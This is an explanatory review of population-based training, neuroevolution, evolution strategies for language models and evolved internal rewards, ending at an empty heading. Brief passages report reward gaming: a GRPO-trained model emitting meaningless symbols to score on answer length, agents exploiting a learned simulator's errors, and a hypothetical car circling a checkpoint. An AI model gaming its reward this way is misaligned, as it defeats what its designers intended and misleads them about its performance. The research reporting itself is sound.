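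FIRE PBT depends on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption. They left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it had no public code and its paper omitted details they needed. Chebykin and colleagues tested it with populations of eight on eight tasks, and it performed worst of the five existing PBT variants. They suspect its sub-populations were too small.

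### Selecting at several frequencies

Doulazmi and colleagues argue that the best way to judge agents' long-term performance is to measure it over a long period. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 agents into four groups of eight and runs PBT in each at a different frequency. The fastest group selects every million steps, and the others every 10, 25 and 50 million. An agent that improves late therefore has fifty times as long to catch up between selections in the slowest group as in the fastest.

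When a group's turn comes, MF-PBT ranks its eight agents. The bottom two become altered copies of the top two, as in ordinary PBT, and the third and fourth carry on unchanged. The fifth and sixth can be replaced by better agents from other groups. An agent that moves from a slower group to a faster one keeps its weights and settings, while one that moves the other way keeps only its weights and takes its settings from the best agent in the slower group. This prevents a low learning rate that produced quick gains from spreading into the slower group.

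In the test tasks, simulated bodies learn to move in Brax, a fast physics simulator. Each method tuned the learning rate and a setting that controls how much the agent explores. The table gives the best agent's score, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
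|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The problem is clearest on Walker2D. PBT was well ahead of random search after 50 million steps, then gained almost nothing in the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. By the end, PBT was behind on every task except Hopper, where the two were nearly level. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, and experiments stopped at 50 million steps would have shown little sign of these problems.

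In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues explain that the task has many tempting but limited solutions, such as running on one leg. To learn to run on two, an agent would first have to run worse, and frequent selection would then remove it.

They also ran ordinary PBT with all 32 agents at each of the four frequencies. Selecting every 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid, and every 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the slower versions beat random search, so waiting longer between selections solves much of the problem, but it is hard to know how long to wait on a new task. MF-PBT matched or beat the single-frequency versions without that knowledge, and on most tasks it also learned faster.

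MF-PBT needs enough agents to fill several groups. For small populations, Chebykin and colleagues propose a single group with a growing interval between selections. Their method starts by selecting after every 1% of the training budget. Each time progress stalls, it restarts with the interval doubled. Half the networks then get new random weights, and the rest get the best networks' weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with noise. On the eight tasks, this beat all five earlier variants at untuned intervals. When each earlier variant was tried at four intervals and scored at its best, only one scored higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

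### Luck in the score

A longer interval gives real differences time to appear, but each score still depends partly on chance. Suppose twenty cars are equally good, and their scores on a single lap follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 118.7, but the winning car's expected score on its next lap is still 100.

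Choosing several winners doesn't remove the effect. The top four cars average about 113 points, and the bottom four, which truncation selection would replace, average about 87.

Averaging over n laps divides the standard deviation by √n. The winner's expected score falls to 105.9 with ten laps, the number of episodes Jaderberg and colleagues averaged over in 2017, and to 100.8 with 512, the number Doulazmi and colleagues used.

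Extra laps improve selection only when the cars differ in skill. Suppose true skill also varies from car to car, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After one lap each, the winner scores about 21 points above the average car, but only 4.2 of those points are skill. Selecting on ten laps raises the winner's skill advantage to 7.9 points, while selecting on 512 raises it only to 9.3. Re-evaluation is therefore most useful when the noise is large compared with the real differences, and when a lap takes little computing compared with the training between selections.

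When evaluation takes a lot of computing, a designer can instead ignore small differences. Xu and colleagues did this with their language models because they kept validation small to leave more computing for training. Their logic validation set had 229 puzzles. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each puzzle and tries each once, its score has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. The best of eight equally good models would then score about 4 points above their true level. Their method therefore requires a set margin in score before any copying, and lets only models in the bottom quarter change.

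Luck can also distort the choice of settings, since a network with a good learning rate may score badly because of an unlucky start. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* suggests judging a setting by the average score of the networks that training with it tends to produce, instead of by the one network that has it. Small experiments, including one in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, indicate that estimating this average can improve selection.

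### Luck in training

A car may also learn a better line through a corner after trying it by chance. This improvement is real, so it would show up however many test laps the car drove. Copying the car spreads the improvement to the rest of the population. Jaderberg and colleagues thought this was one of the main ways PBT helped reinforcement learning agents.

Doulazmi and colleagues tested the idea by switching off the tuning. All 32 agents kept the same default settings throughout, and the selection step copied only weights. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, these agents did better than 32 agents trained independently, so selection can improve results without finding better settings. PBT did worse on both tasks when it also tuned the settings, which suggests that tuning caused a collapse that copying alone had avoided. But the default settings were already good, so tuning had less room to improve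 results than it would on a new task.

MF-PBT improved performance significantly in this test too, again without changing any settings. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the gains from population methods comes from spreading lucky discoveries rather than from tuning. If a paper reports only the final score of a tuned population, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

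The same test also showed that copying alone can hurt performance. PBT sometimes fell behind the independent agents even though every agent had the same fixed settings, so hyperparameter collapse couldn't be the cause. Doulazmi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to lost variety.

### When copies of one ancestor take over

Selection reduces variety even when the choice is random. In the earlier example of twenty equally good cars, suppose the bottom four copy cars from the top four after every round. The chance that two cars picked at random descend from different original cars then falls by about 2.9% per round, reaching a half after 24 rounds and about 5% after 100. Ordinary PBT in the billion-step Brax experiments went through about 1,000 rounds. If some cars are better and pass on their advantage, the descendants of one car take over sooner.

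Cars with the same ancestor still differ, because each keeps learning from its own laps. Losing variety matters most when the ancestor had settled on a limited solution that further training can't easily move its descendants away from. If all the surviving humanoids descend from one that ran on one leg, they may never learn to run on two.

The language models that Xu and colleagues trained scored more alike when they copied weights. With good starting settings, the best of eight independent models beat the worst by about five percentage points on the test puzzles. The gap was only 0.2 points when the models copied weights but never altered their settings. Models with equal scores may still solve different puzzles, but Xu and colleagues warn that overly frequent copying reduces diversity, and they set their margins partly for that reason.

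The simplest remedy is a larger population, which Chen writes gives agents that improve late a better chance of surviving and catching up. The Brax results are mixed. Raising the population from 32 to 80 agents greatly improved ordinary PBT on Hopper but wasn't enough on Walker2D, and on Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32. Doulazmi and colleagues suggest that a large population finds a tempting solution sooner and that copying then spreads it to every agent.

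Saving old networks doesn't reliably restore variety either. Doulazmi and colleagues tried a version of PBT that kept the 16 best agents seen so far and periodically put them back into the population. This helped on Hopper, where agents sometimes lost what they had learned. On Humanoid, the saved agents soon all had the same limited solution.

Waymo and DeepMind used two methods to protect variety directly. One was to divide the population into niches, sub-groups whose networks compete only with one another, so a family that wins in one niche can't displace the networks in another. But each niche is a small population, and useful discoveries stay inside it. Doulazmi and colleagues got worse results when they ran their four groups without any movement between them than when they used MF-PBT's one-sided exchange.

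The other method, fitness sharing, gives unusual networks an advantage. The textbook version divides each network's score by the number of networks similar to it, including itself. Three nearly identical networks that score 90 would each count as 30, while a different network that scores 60 would keep its 60 and survive. The designer has to decide what counts as similar, and a network can be unusual simply because it is bad. Chen doesn't say how Waymo measured similarity, or how much of the 24% reduction came from niches and fitness sharing.

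## Evolving network weights directly, with simulated racing as the test

A family of methods older than PBT trains networks without gradients. Each car's network weights stay fixed while it drives, and only its score determines its influence on the next generation. Racing suits these methods because a simulated lap takes little computation and gives an obvious score.

### A genetic algorithm step by step

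Suppose 100 cars each have a network with 1,000 weights, set at random. One generation of a genetic algorithm then has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Evaluate. Every car drives for a minute, and its fitness is the distance it covers.
2. Keep the best. The ten cars that got furthest become parents, and the rest drop out.
3. Mutate. Each new car copies a parent's weights and adds a small random number to every one: w′ = w + σε. Here ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the mutation.
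4. Recombine, if the designer wants it. A new car takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another before it mutates.

Most versions also copy a few of the best cars unchanged into the next generation, which researchers call elitism. Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, did this with the top 10%. Elitism prevents a good driver from being lost to a bad mutation, but it can also preserve one that was just lucky. The same loop can evolve formulas instead of networks, such as rules for dispatching vehicles.

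A network with a single weight θ illustrates the search. Let its score be f(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. A parent with θ = 0 scores −9. If its two children have weights of 1 and −1, they score −4 and −16, so the child with weight 1 becomes the next parent. If its children then have weights of 2 and 0, the one with weight 2 scores higher and becomes the parent in turn.

With 1,000 weights, most of each mutation is wasted. Suppose that, near the parent, only one combination of changes makes the car faster. A mutation moves each child along that direction by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and the best of 100 children moves about 2.5σ in the useful direction. But the mutation also changes the weights in 999 other directions, so its total length is about σ√1,000, or 32σ. Only about 8% of that child's movement is useful. The rest is harmless unless the other directions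 also affect driving, in which case the designer has to keep σ small and progress is slow.

Recombining two good networks can produce a bad one, because they may use different neurons for the same function. In one network, the first hidden neuron might respond to the left edge of the track and the second to the right edge, while in another equally good network the two are swapped. A child that takes its first neuron from one parent and its second from the other may have two neurons that respond to the left edge and none that responds to the right. Some genetic algorithms for large networks therefore use mutation alone.

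### NEAT: evolving the shape of the network as well

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) in 2002. It evolves a network's connections together with their weights. The first generation has minimal networks, usually with inputs connected directly to outputs. Later mutations can add a connection between two neurons or split an existing connection by inserting a new neuron.

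Each new connection gets a permanent number, called its historical marking, which its copies keep. For example, one parent might have connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a less fit parent might have 1, 2 and 4. Their child takes connections 1 and 2 from either parent and, in the usual version, 3 and 5 from the fitter one. The algorithm uses the numbers to match connections with the same origin, so it doesn't have to infer this from their positions in the network.

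NEAT also has to protect new structure. An extra neuron often makes a car slower at first, because evolution hasn't yet tuned the weights around it. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and applies fitness sharing, one of the methods Waymo later used to protect variety. A newly altered network competes mainly with its own species, so it has a few generations to improve.

Pontes-Filho and colleagues extended NEAT to evolve which neurons connect and the rule by which each connection changes with experience, but not the weights themselves. Every agent starts with random weights and has to learn within its lifetime. Fairly small networks solved three tasks whose conditions changed while the agent was alive: finding food, imitating logic gates and balancing a pole on a cart.

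### Evolution strategies: estimating a slope from scores

A genetic algorithm copies the winners and ignores how badly the others did. An evolution strategy uses every score. It keeps one set of weights θ, tests N randomly altered versions of it, and combines the results into an estimate of the slope, the direction in which the score rises:

slope ≈ (1/Nσ) × sum of f(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

The method weights each random change εᵢ by the score it produced, then moves θ by the learning rate α times the slope.

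Take the same score, f(θ) = −(θ − 3)², with θ = 0 and σ = 1. The two test points +1 and −1 score −4 and −16, so

slope ≈ ½ × [(−4)(+1) + (−16)(−1)] = 6

The true slope of this function is −2(θ − 3), which is also 6 at θ = 0. With α = 0.1, θ moves to 0.6 and the score rises from −9 to −5.76. The next pair of test points, 1.6 and −0.4, gives a slope of 4.8, which is again exact.

The estimates are exact because the function is quadratic and the test points come in opposite pairs. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that such a pair gives the exact slope along its own direction for any quadratic, however far apart the points are. For other functions the distance matters. For example, θ³ has a slope of 0 at θ = 0, but test points at +1 and −1 give an estimate of 1, and points at +0.1 and −0.1 give 0.01.

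Pairing also keeps both test points from landing at +1, where the formula would have given ½ × (−4 − 4) = −4, which points away from the answer. Many versions instead rescale the scores so that each generation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example, −4 and −16 become +1 and −1. This preserves the direction but loses the steepness, so θ would move by 0.1 instead of 0.6.

An evolution strategy can also improve a score that has no usable slope. Suppose a car scores 1 if it gets round a corner and 0 if it doesn't, and it succeeds only when θ is above 1. At θ = 0, a small change doesn't affect the score, so a gradient method has no direction to follow. With σ = 1, about 16% of the altered versions succeed, all of them with a higher θ, so the estimate favours increasing θ. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain this as smoothing in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*.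 The method increases the average score of networks sampled around θ, which changes smoothly even where the score itself jumps.

An evolution strategy raises the average score of slightly altered copies of a network, and this can change which behaviour wins. Suppose one racing line scores 100 but passes so close to the wall that 30% of slightly altered cars crash and score nothing. Another scores 80 and leaves enough room that none crash. The averages are 70 and 80, so an evolution strategy selects the second line, while a genetic algorithm that keeps its single best car selects the first. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment consistent with this, in which networks trained by an evolution strategy withstood random changes to their weights better than networks trained on the score of a single solution.

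### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

With one weight, there are only two directions to try. With a thousand, a random change alters all of them at once, and the score doesn't show which changes helped. Kaya and Hashemi work out the error for a score that is locally a straight slope. With d weights and N pairs of test points,

average squared error = (d + 1)/N × (length of the true slope)²

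With 1,000 weights and 100 pairs of laps, the error in the estimated slope is typically about three times as long as the slope itself. A network with a million weights needs about a million pairs to bring the error down to the length of the slope. Training can still progress because the errors point in random directions and partly cancel over many small steps, while the movement along the true slope adds up.

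Reinforcement learning has a different weakness because it tries random actions instead of random weights. Qiu and colleagues cite an analysis in which searching over weights gets harder with the square of the number of weights, while searching over actions gets harder with the fourth power of the length of the task. Evolution strategies should therefore be better suited to long tasks with a single score at the end than to short ones with frequent rewards.

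### Why the method runs well in parallel

An evolution strategy needs many laps, but it can run them all at once. Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Every worker starts with the same weights θ and a list of everyone's seeds. It uses its own seed to change the weights randomly, drives, and sends its score to the other workers. Each worker can then recreate the others' changes from their seeds and use the scores to compute the same new θ.

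The workers therefore only have to exchange scores. For a network with a million weights, a gradient takes about 4 megabytes, while a score takes 4 bytes. Sarkar and colleagues write that training speed on large clusters increases almost in proportion to the number of machines.

This was the main attraction of *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 work that revived the method for deep networks. Its results on control tasks and games were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, though Qiu and colleagues note that the evolution strategy needed more experience to reach them. Later accounts differ on its population size. Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, and Qiu and colleagues give 10,000.

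### Evolved racing drivers

In *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, Togelius (2007) evolved neural networks to drive in a simple car racing simulator. He found that general driving skill differs from the ability to drive one track. General skill came from incremental evolution, which makes the task harder as the drivers improve.

General drivers were also good starting points for specialists. When Togelius continued evolving them on a single track, they became fitter there than drivers evolved on that track from the beginning. On some tracks, only drivers that had started as generalists could complete a lap. A likely reason is a flat fitness landscape like the one in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, since every random network may crash at the first corner.

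Togelius also evolved drivers in simulation that could control a real radio-controlled model car. He used several different models of the car's movement during evolution, so that a driver couldn't succeed by relying on an error in any one of them. In a separate experiment with several competing populations, the types of network that improved fastest ended up with lower fitness than slower ones, a result he called unexpected. PBT selects on short-term performance, so it penalises networks that improve slowly but end up better.

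These early drivers had small networks. Driving from camera images needs far more weights, because every pixel is an input. Koutník, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evolved networks with over a million weights to drive in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, using images from the driver's seat. The genes held a much smaller set of coefficients that described the pattern of the weights, similar to how image compression describes a picture.

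A year later, Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez compressed the image instead. One evolved network reduced each image to a short list of features, and a very small second network used the list to drive. This solved a task that had previously required more than a million weights.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a similar division in *World Models*. They trained two large networks by gradient descent on recordings of random driving, one to compress the image and the other to predict what would come next. Evolution trained only the 867 weights of the controller, which turned the networks' outputs into steering, acceleration and braking. The test was CarRacing, a simulated track seen from above, with a new layout for every attempt. A car earns up to 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 for every frame it takes. The task counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 attempts.

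The controller's 867 weights were evolved with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns to make larger random changes in directions that have improved the score. To do this, it stores a number for every pair of weights, which means about 376,000 numbers for 867 weights but roughly 500 billion for a million. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller drove 16 tracks. After 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million drives, the best controller averaged just over 900. The reported result over 100 tracks was 906, with a standard deviation of 21.

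The controller drove more steadily and took sharp corners well when its inputs included the prediction network's output. Without that output, it averaged a score of 632, wobbled along the track and missed sharp corners. In a second task, a shooting game, agents trained inside the learned simulator exploited the simulator's errors.

Risi and Stanley (2019) then trained all three parts together using a simple genetic algorithm and no gradients, in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*. The best network averaged 903, almost the same as before, but its driving varied more from track to track, with a standard deviation of 72. Qiu and colleagues say the networks in this line of work had up to about four million weights. Evolution could therefore train the whole driver, including its vision, although the largest driving systems since then have learned using gradients.

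### Thirty altered copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights, far more than four million, and tested only 30 altered copies per update. This result is unexpected if the noise grows with the number of weights, because an evolution strategy should then be useless at that size.

Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared their method with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely.

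The evolution strategy outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models. It raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. In most cases it matched them with less than a fifth as many training examples. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution run but searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run, which should have favoured PPO and GRPO.

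Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce the advantage. They compared Qiu and colleagues' code with a different implementation of GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown for the two models both groups tested.

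| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The two groups got nearly the same result from the evolution strategy on the Llama model, so their disagreement comes almost entirely from GRPO. Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within three or four points of each other, but the gap here is 22 points. They suggest that differences in the GRPO code, settings or testing may explain the disagreement. A weak baseline in the first study would explain most of it.

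It is still unclear why 30 copies are enough, since the formula above gives an error about 7,000 times as long as the true slope for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues suspect that few directions matter when a model has already learned most of what it needs. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites work showing that the score curves in only a small number of directions during such training. Random movement in the other directions would then have little effect. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains on the trained task came from a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones. It also found that larger models needed smaller populations, the opposite of what the number of weights alone would suggest.

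### What the random changes do to other skills

Abdi and colleagues used HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue, to test whether changes that don't affect Countdown affect something else. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed level with GRPO.

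The evolution strategy moved the weights about a thousand times further from the original model than GRPO did. It changed most of them, while GRPO left around 95% practically unchanged. This is hard to avoid with an evolution strategy. With 30 copies and a learning rate of 0.0005, which Qiu and colleagues used in one experiment, noise alone moves a typical weight by about 0.00009 per update, before rounding. That is about 90 times the threshold of 0.000001 at which Abdi and colleagues counted a weight as changed.

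Ba and colleagues accept that the weights move a long way but dispute that this must cause forgetting. In their experiments, models largely kept their other skills under suitable training settings. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting. Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task, and repeating these for hundreds of updates could cause a model to lose other skills. But models trained with GRPO on the same examples didn't forget, so the small training set can't be the whole explanation.

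Ba and colleagues also found that evolution strategies had an advantage over GRPO when a model could try a question several times. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every question. The first does better with one attempt. With 16 attempts, it still solves half the questions, but the second solves nearly all of them. GRPO tended to produce models more like the first. It gave larger average gains with one attempt, while the evolution strategy did better with 16 or 32. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on school mathematics did worse than the untrained model at both 16 and 32 attempts.

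### EGGROLL: cheaper random changes and much larger populations

The population is only thirty copies partly because each copy needs its own random number for every weight. A single block of weights in a language model may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, and moving that many through memory for every copy takes most of the running time. EGGROLL, the method Sarkar and colleagues propose, draws one random list a for the rows and another, b, for the columns. It changes the weight in row i and column j by an amount proportional to aᵢ × bⱼ, so two lists of 4,096 numbers describe the whole change.

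All the copies can also share most of the calculation. If W is the block of weights and x its input, then

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b · x)

The graphics processor does the multiplications by W for all the copies together, then adds a correction for each copy that takes little computation. Sarkar and colleagues report training billion-weight models up to a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies, at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

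Each change is more restricted than full random noise, but the update averages many changes, so the result isn't restricted in the same way. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a block of this size, the restriction adds only 0.098% to the squared error. They also construct a score on which the simplified method moves away from the best point, though this happens only if the score bends sharply within the range of the random changes.

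The largest experiment trained a small language model from scratch, using 1,048,576 altered copies on one graphics processor. It used only whole-number arithmetic, which is awkward for gradient methods. The model predicted text slightly better than a gradient-trained network of a different design (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better) but needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Evolution from scratch is therefore possible at this scale but far from practical, except perhaps where data is scarcer than computing power.

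EGGROLL compares better when the model has already learned a great deal. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. RWKV uses little memory per copy, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate 64. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally. On 16 reinforcement learning tasks with small networks, EGGROLL beat an ordinary evolution strategy on seven, matched it on seven and lost on two.

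Kaya and Hashemi then removed the paired test points. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests each random change once and compares its score with the average score of the others. In the one-weight example, it gives a slope of 12 when the two test points fall on opposite sides and 0 when they fall on the same side, so it is still right on average. After the same training time, a 14-billion-weight model scored 79.1% on a set of school mathematics problems with LOO-ROLL and 71.2% with EGGROLL.

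On these tasks, the gain came from using the saved time for more updates, which averaged 523 instead of 200 in one experiment. When Kaya and Hashemi instead spent the saved tests on more random changes per update, the squared error of the estimates halved but the models scored about the same.

### Whether averaging protects against a gamed score

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less likely to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designers wanted. They trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols, which a stronger penalty for departing from the original model prevented. With the evolution strategy, the model earned similar rewards and never produced the symbols, even without such a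 penalty.

They attribute this to the same averaging that favours the racing line that leaves a margin for error. If a trick works only with exact weights, most altered copies will fail at it and the average will be low. The evidence comes from one task with four runs per setting, and the explanation covers only fragile tricks. A car that collects points by circling a checkpoint will probably keep circling after a small change to its weights, so averaging would reward the trick as readily as good driving.

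## Evolving the reward: competition, cooperation and deception

In the racing and language-model experiments, people defined the score and evolution adjusted the weights. Evolution can also adjust the reward. Each agent then inherits the internal reward it learns from, while fitness still determines whether it has offspring.

Suppose a forager eats 100 berries in its life. Red berries give 2 units of energy and blue berries give 1, and fitness is the total energy. Some foragers inherit a reward of one point for each red berry and nothing for blue. Others inherit the reverse. Each forager learns to pick its rewarded colour 90 times out of 100. Later, the red berries turn mildly poisonous, and each one takes away 1 unit of energy.

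| Forager | Internal reward earned | Energy while red is nutritious | Energy after red turns poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for red | 90 | 190 | −80 |
| Rewarded for blue | 90 | 110 | 80 |
| Doesn't learn, picks at random | none | 150 | 0 |

While red berries are nutritious, selection favours the foragers rewarded for red. After the change they still earn 90 points, so a chart of their reward would show nothing wrong, but they do worse than foragers that never learned. Selection can correct this only if some foragers rewarded for blue are left or mutation produces new ones.

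Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning improves an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn way to judge how its actions affect its fitness. Pain does this for many kinds of injury. They also argue that such a motivation system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

### Ackley and Littman's inherited evaluation

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls that hurt them.

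Each agent had two small networks. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. The agent's genes set this network's weights, which stayed fixed for life. The action network chose which way to move. It started with inherited weights and then learned from the evaluation network. Moves that raised the evaluation became more likely in similar situations, and moves that lowered it became less likely.

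An agent that inherits a high evaluation for being near plants learns to approach them, whereas one that inherits a high evaluation for being near carnivores learns to approach carnivores and will probably die before it has many offspring. Selection therefore favours the first agent without anyone having to write a reward for eating or a penalty for being attacked.

Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more successfully with both learning and evolution than with either alone. They gave no error estimates or statistical tests, according to *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026). Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world because the original code and many of its settings were unavailable. They ran 4,000 trials of each version, for up to 2,000 steps, and recorded when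 the last agent died.

| Version | Average survival, in steps | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning came first again, but only 61 steps ahead of learning alone. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. Selection has little time to work in 2,000 steps, whereas the original study followed one population for more than three million. Each mutation is also more likely to harm a network than to improve it. The preprint's description of its survival curves conflicts with this table, placing learning alone among the weakest versions, so the smaller differences need checking.

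The design of the action network mattered more than evolution did. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of if-then rules that could also learn. These agents survived for 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and for 1,149 with learning alone. Both groups survived longer than the neural agents that had learning and evolution.

In the original study's long run, behaviour that agents had first learned gradually became inborn. This is the Baldwin effect, which Hinton and Nowlan had already shown in simulation. Ackley and Littman also described shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. If agents are born heading for plants and away from carnivores, a mutation that makes carnivores seem attractive may do little harm, because the agents rarely get close to them. Such mutations can accumulate, so an internal reward can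 drift away from fitness even while the world stays the same and the agents still behave well. The fault appears only when the agents face an unfamiliar situation.

### Capture the Flag: evolved rewards in a team game

In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained thirty Capture the Flag agents that also learned from evolved internal rewards. The journal version appeared in 2019. The agents' scores against people are now mainly of historical interest, but the work is still useful here because it compared evolved rewards with rewards written by hand.

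Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map of rooms and corridors or on open, hilly ground. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, if its own team's flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. Each agent saw only the screen image and its game points, and the map was different in almost every game.

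As a reward, winning has the same drawback as lap time, because an agent gets only one result after 4,500 actions. Agents that trained against copies of themselves with only this reward learned nothing.

The designers therefore listed 13 events that could earn a reward or penalty, including picking up a flag, tagging an opponent and seeing the other side capture a flag. Each agent had its own number for each event. The sizes of these numbers were initially random, between 0.1 and 10, but the eight helpful events always began as rewards and the five harmful ones as penalties.

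Selection used population-based training (PBT). At intervals, the system paired an agent with another picked at random and estimated how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the stronger agent's estimated win rate met the 70% threshold, the weaker agent copied its network, reward table and hyperparameters. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by a fifth. After a change, the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

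Multiplying a reward by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign. Evolution could weight tagging ten times more heavily than flags, but it couldn't reward an agent for being tagged or add a fourteenth event, because people had already decided what was good and bad. In Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks, evolution could change that too.

#### Matching players by skill

The estimates of who would win came from Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, and

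probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the team's rating minus the opponents'. If each member of one team is rated 100 points above each member of the other, D is 200 and the stronger team should win about 76% of games. A 70% chance corresponds to a lead of about 74 points per player.

The ratings also determined who played together. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then three more, favouring those it would beat about half the time. An agent it would beat 83% of the time was about a seventh as likely to be picked as an evenly matched one. Close games are more informative, because a team that always wins or always loses gets the same result whatever it does.

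Newly copied agents and strong agents could each meet opponents of their own standard. But each agent's reward table was therefore tested with particular teammates and opponents, so a large reward for tagging might help win games in this population and be less useful in another.

#### What the evolved rewards changed

Training lasted about 450,000 games. The agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for losing a flag to the opponents each doubled. Home defence became more common over the same period. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The changes in behaviour are consistent with the changes in reward, but the agents were also improving and meeting better opponents, so timing alone can't show that the rewards caused the new tactics.

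Comparing versions of the agent gives better evidence. One version trained in a population under PBT but used the game's standard points as its rewards: 6 for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate does, 2 for tagging a flag carrier, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging anyone else. Another was identical except that its rewards evolved. Jaderberg and colleagues tested these and other versions on a task the agents hadn't trained for, in which two copies of an agent collect flags with no opponents.

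| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population with PBT, standard points | 14 |
| Population with PBT, evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Scripted players supplied with the original game scored 14. Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, and the better network raised it by another 14. In full games, the complete agent became much stronger than the best human players tested, while agents trained by self-play with the standard points levelled off below those players. Selection therefore contributed a good deal, but each agent learned all its skills by gradient learning during its own life, and the design of the network mattered at least as much as selection on this task.

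#### Results against people

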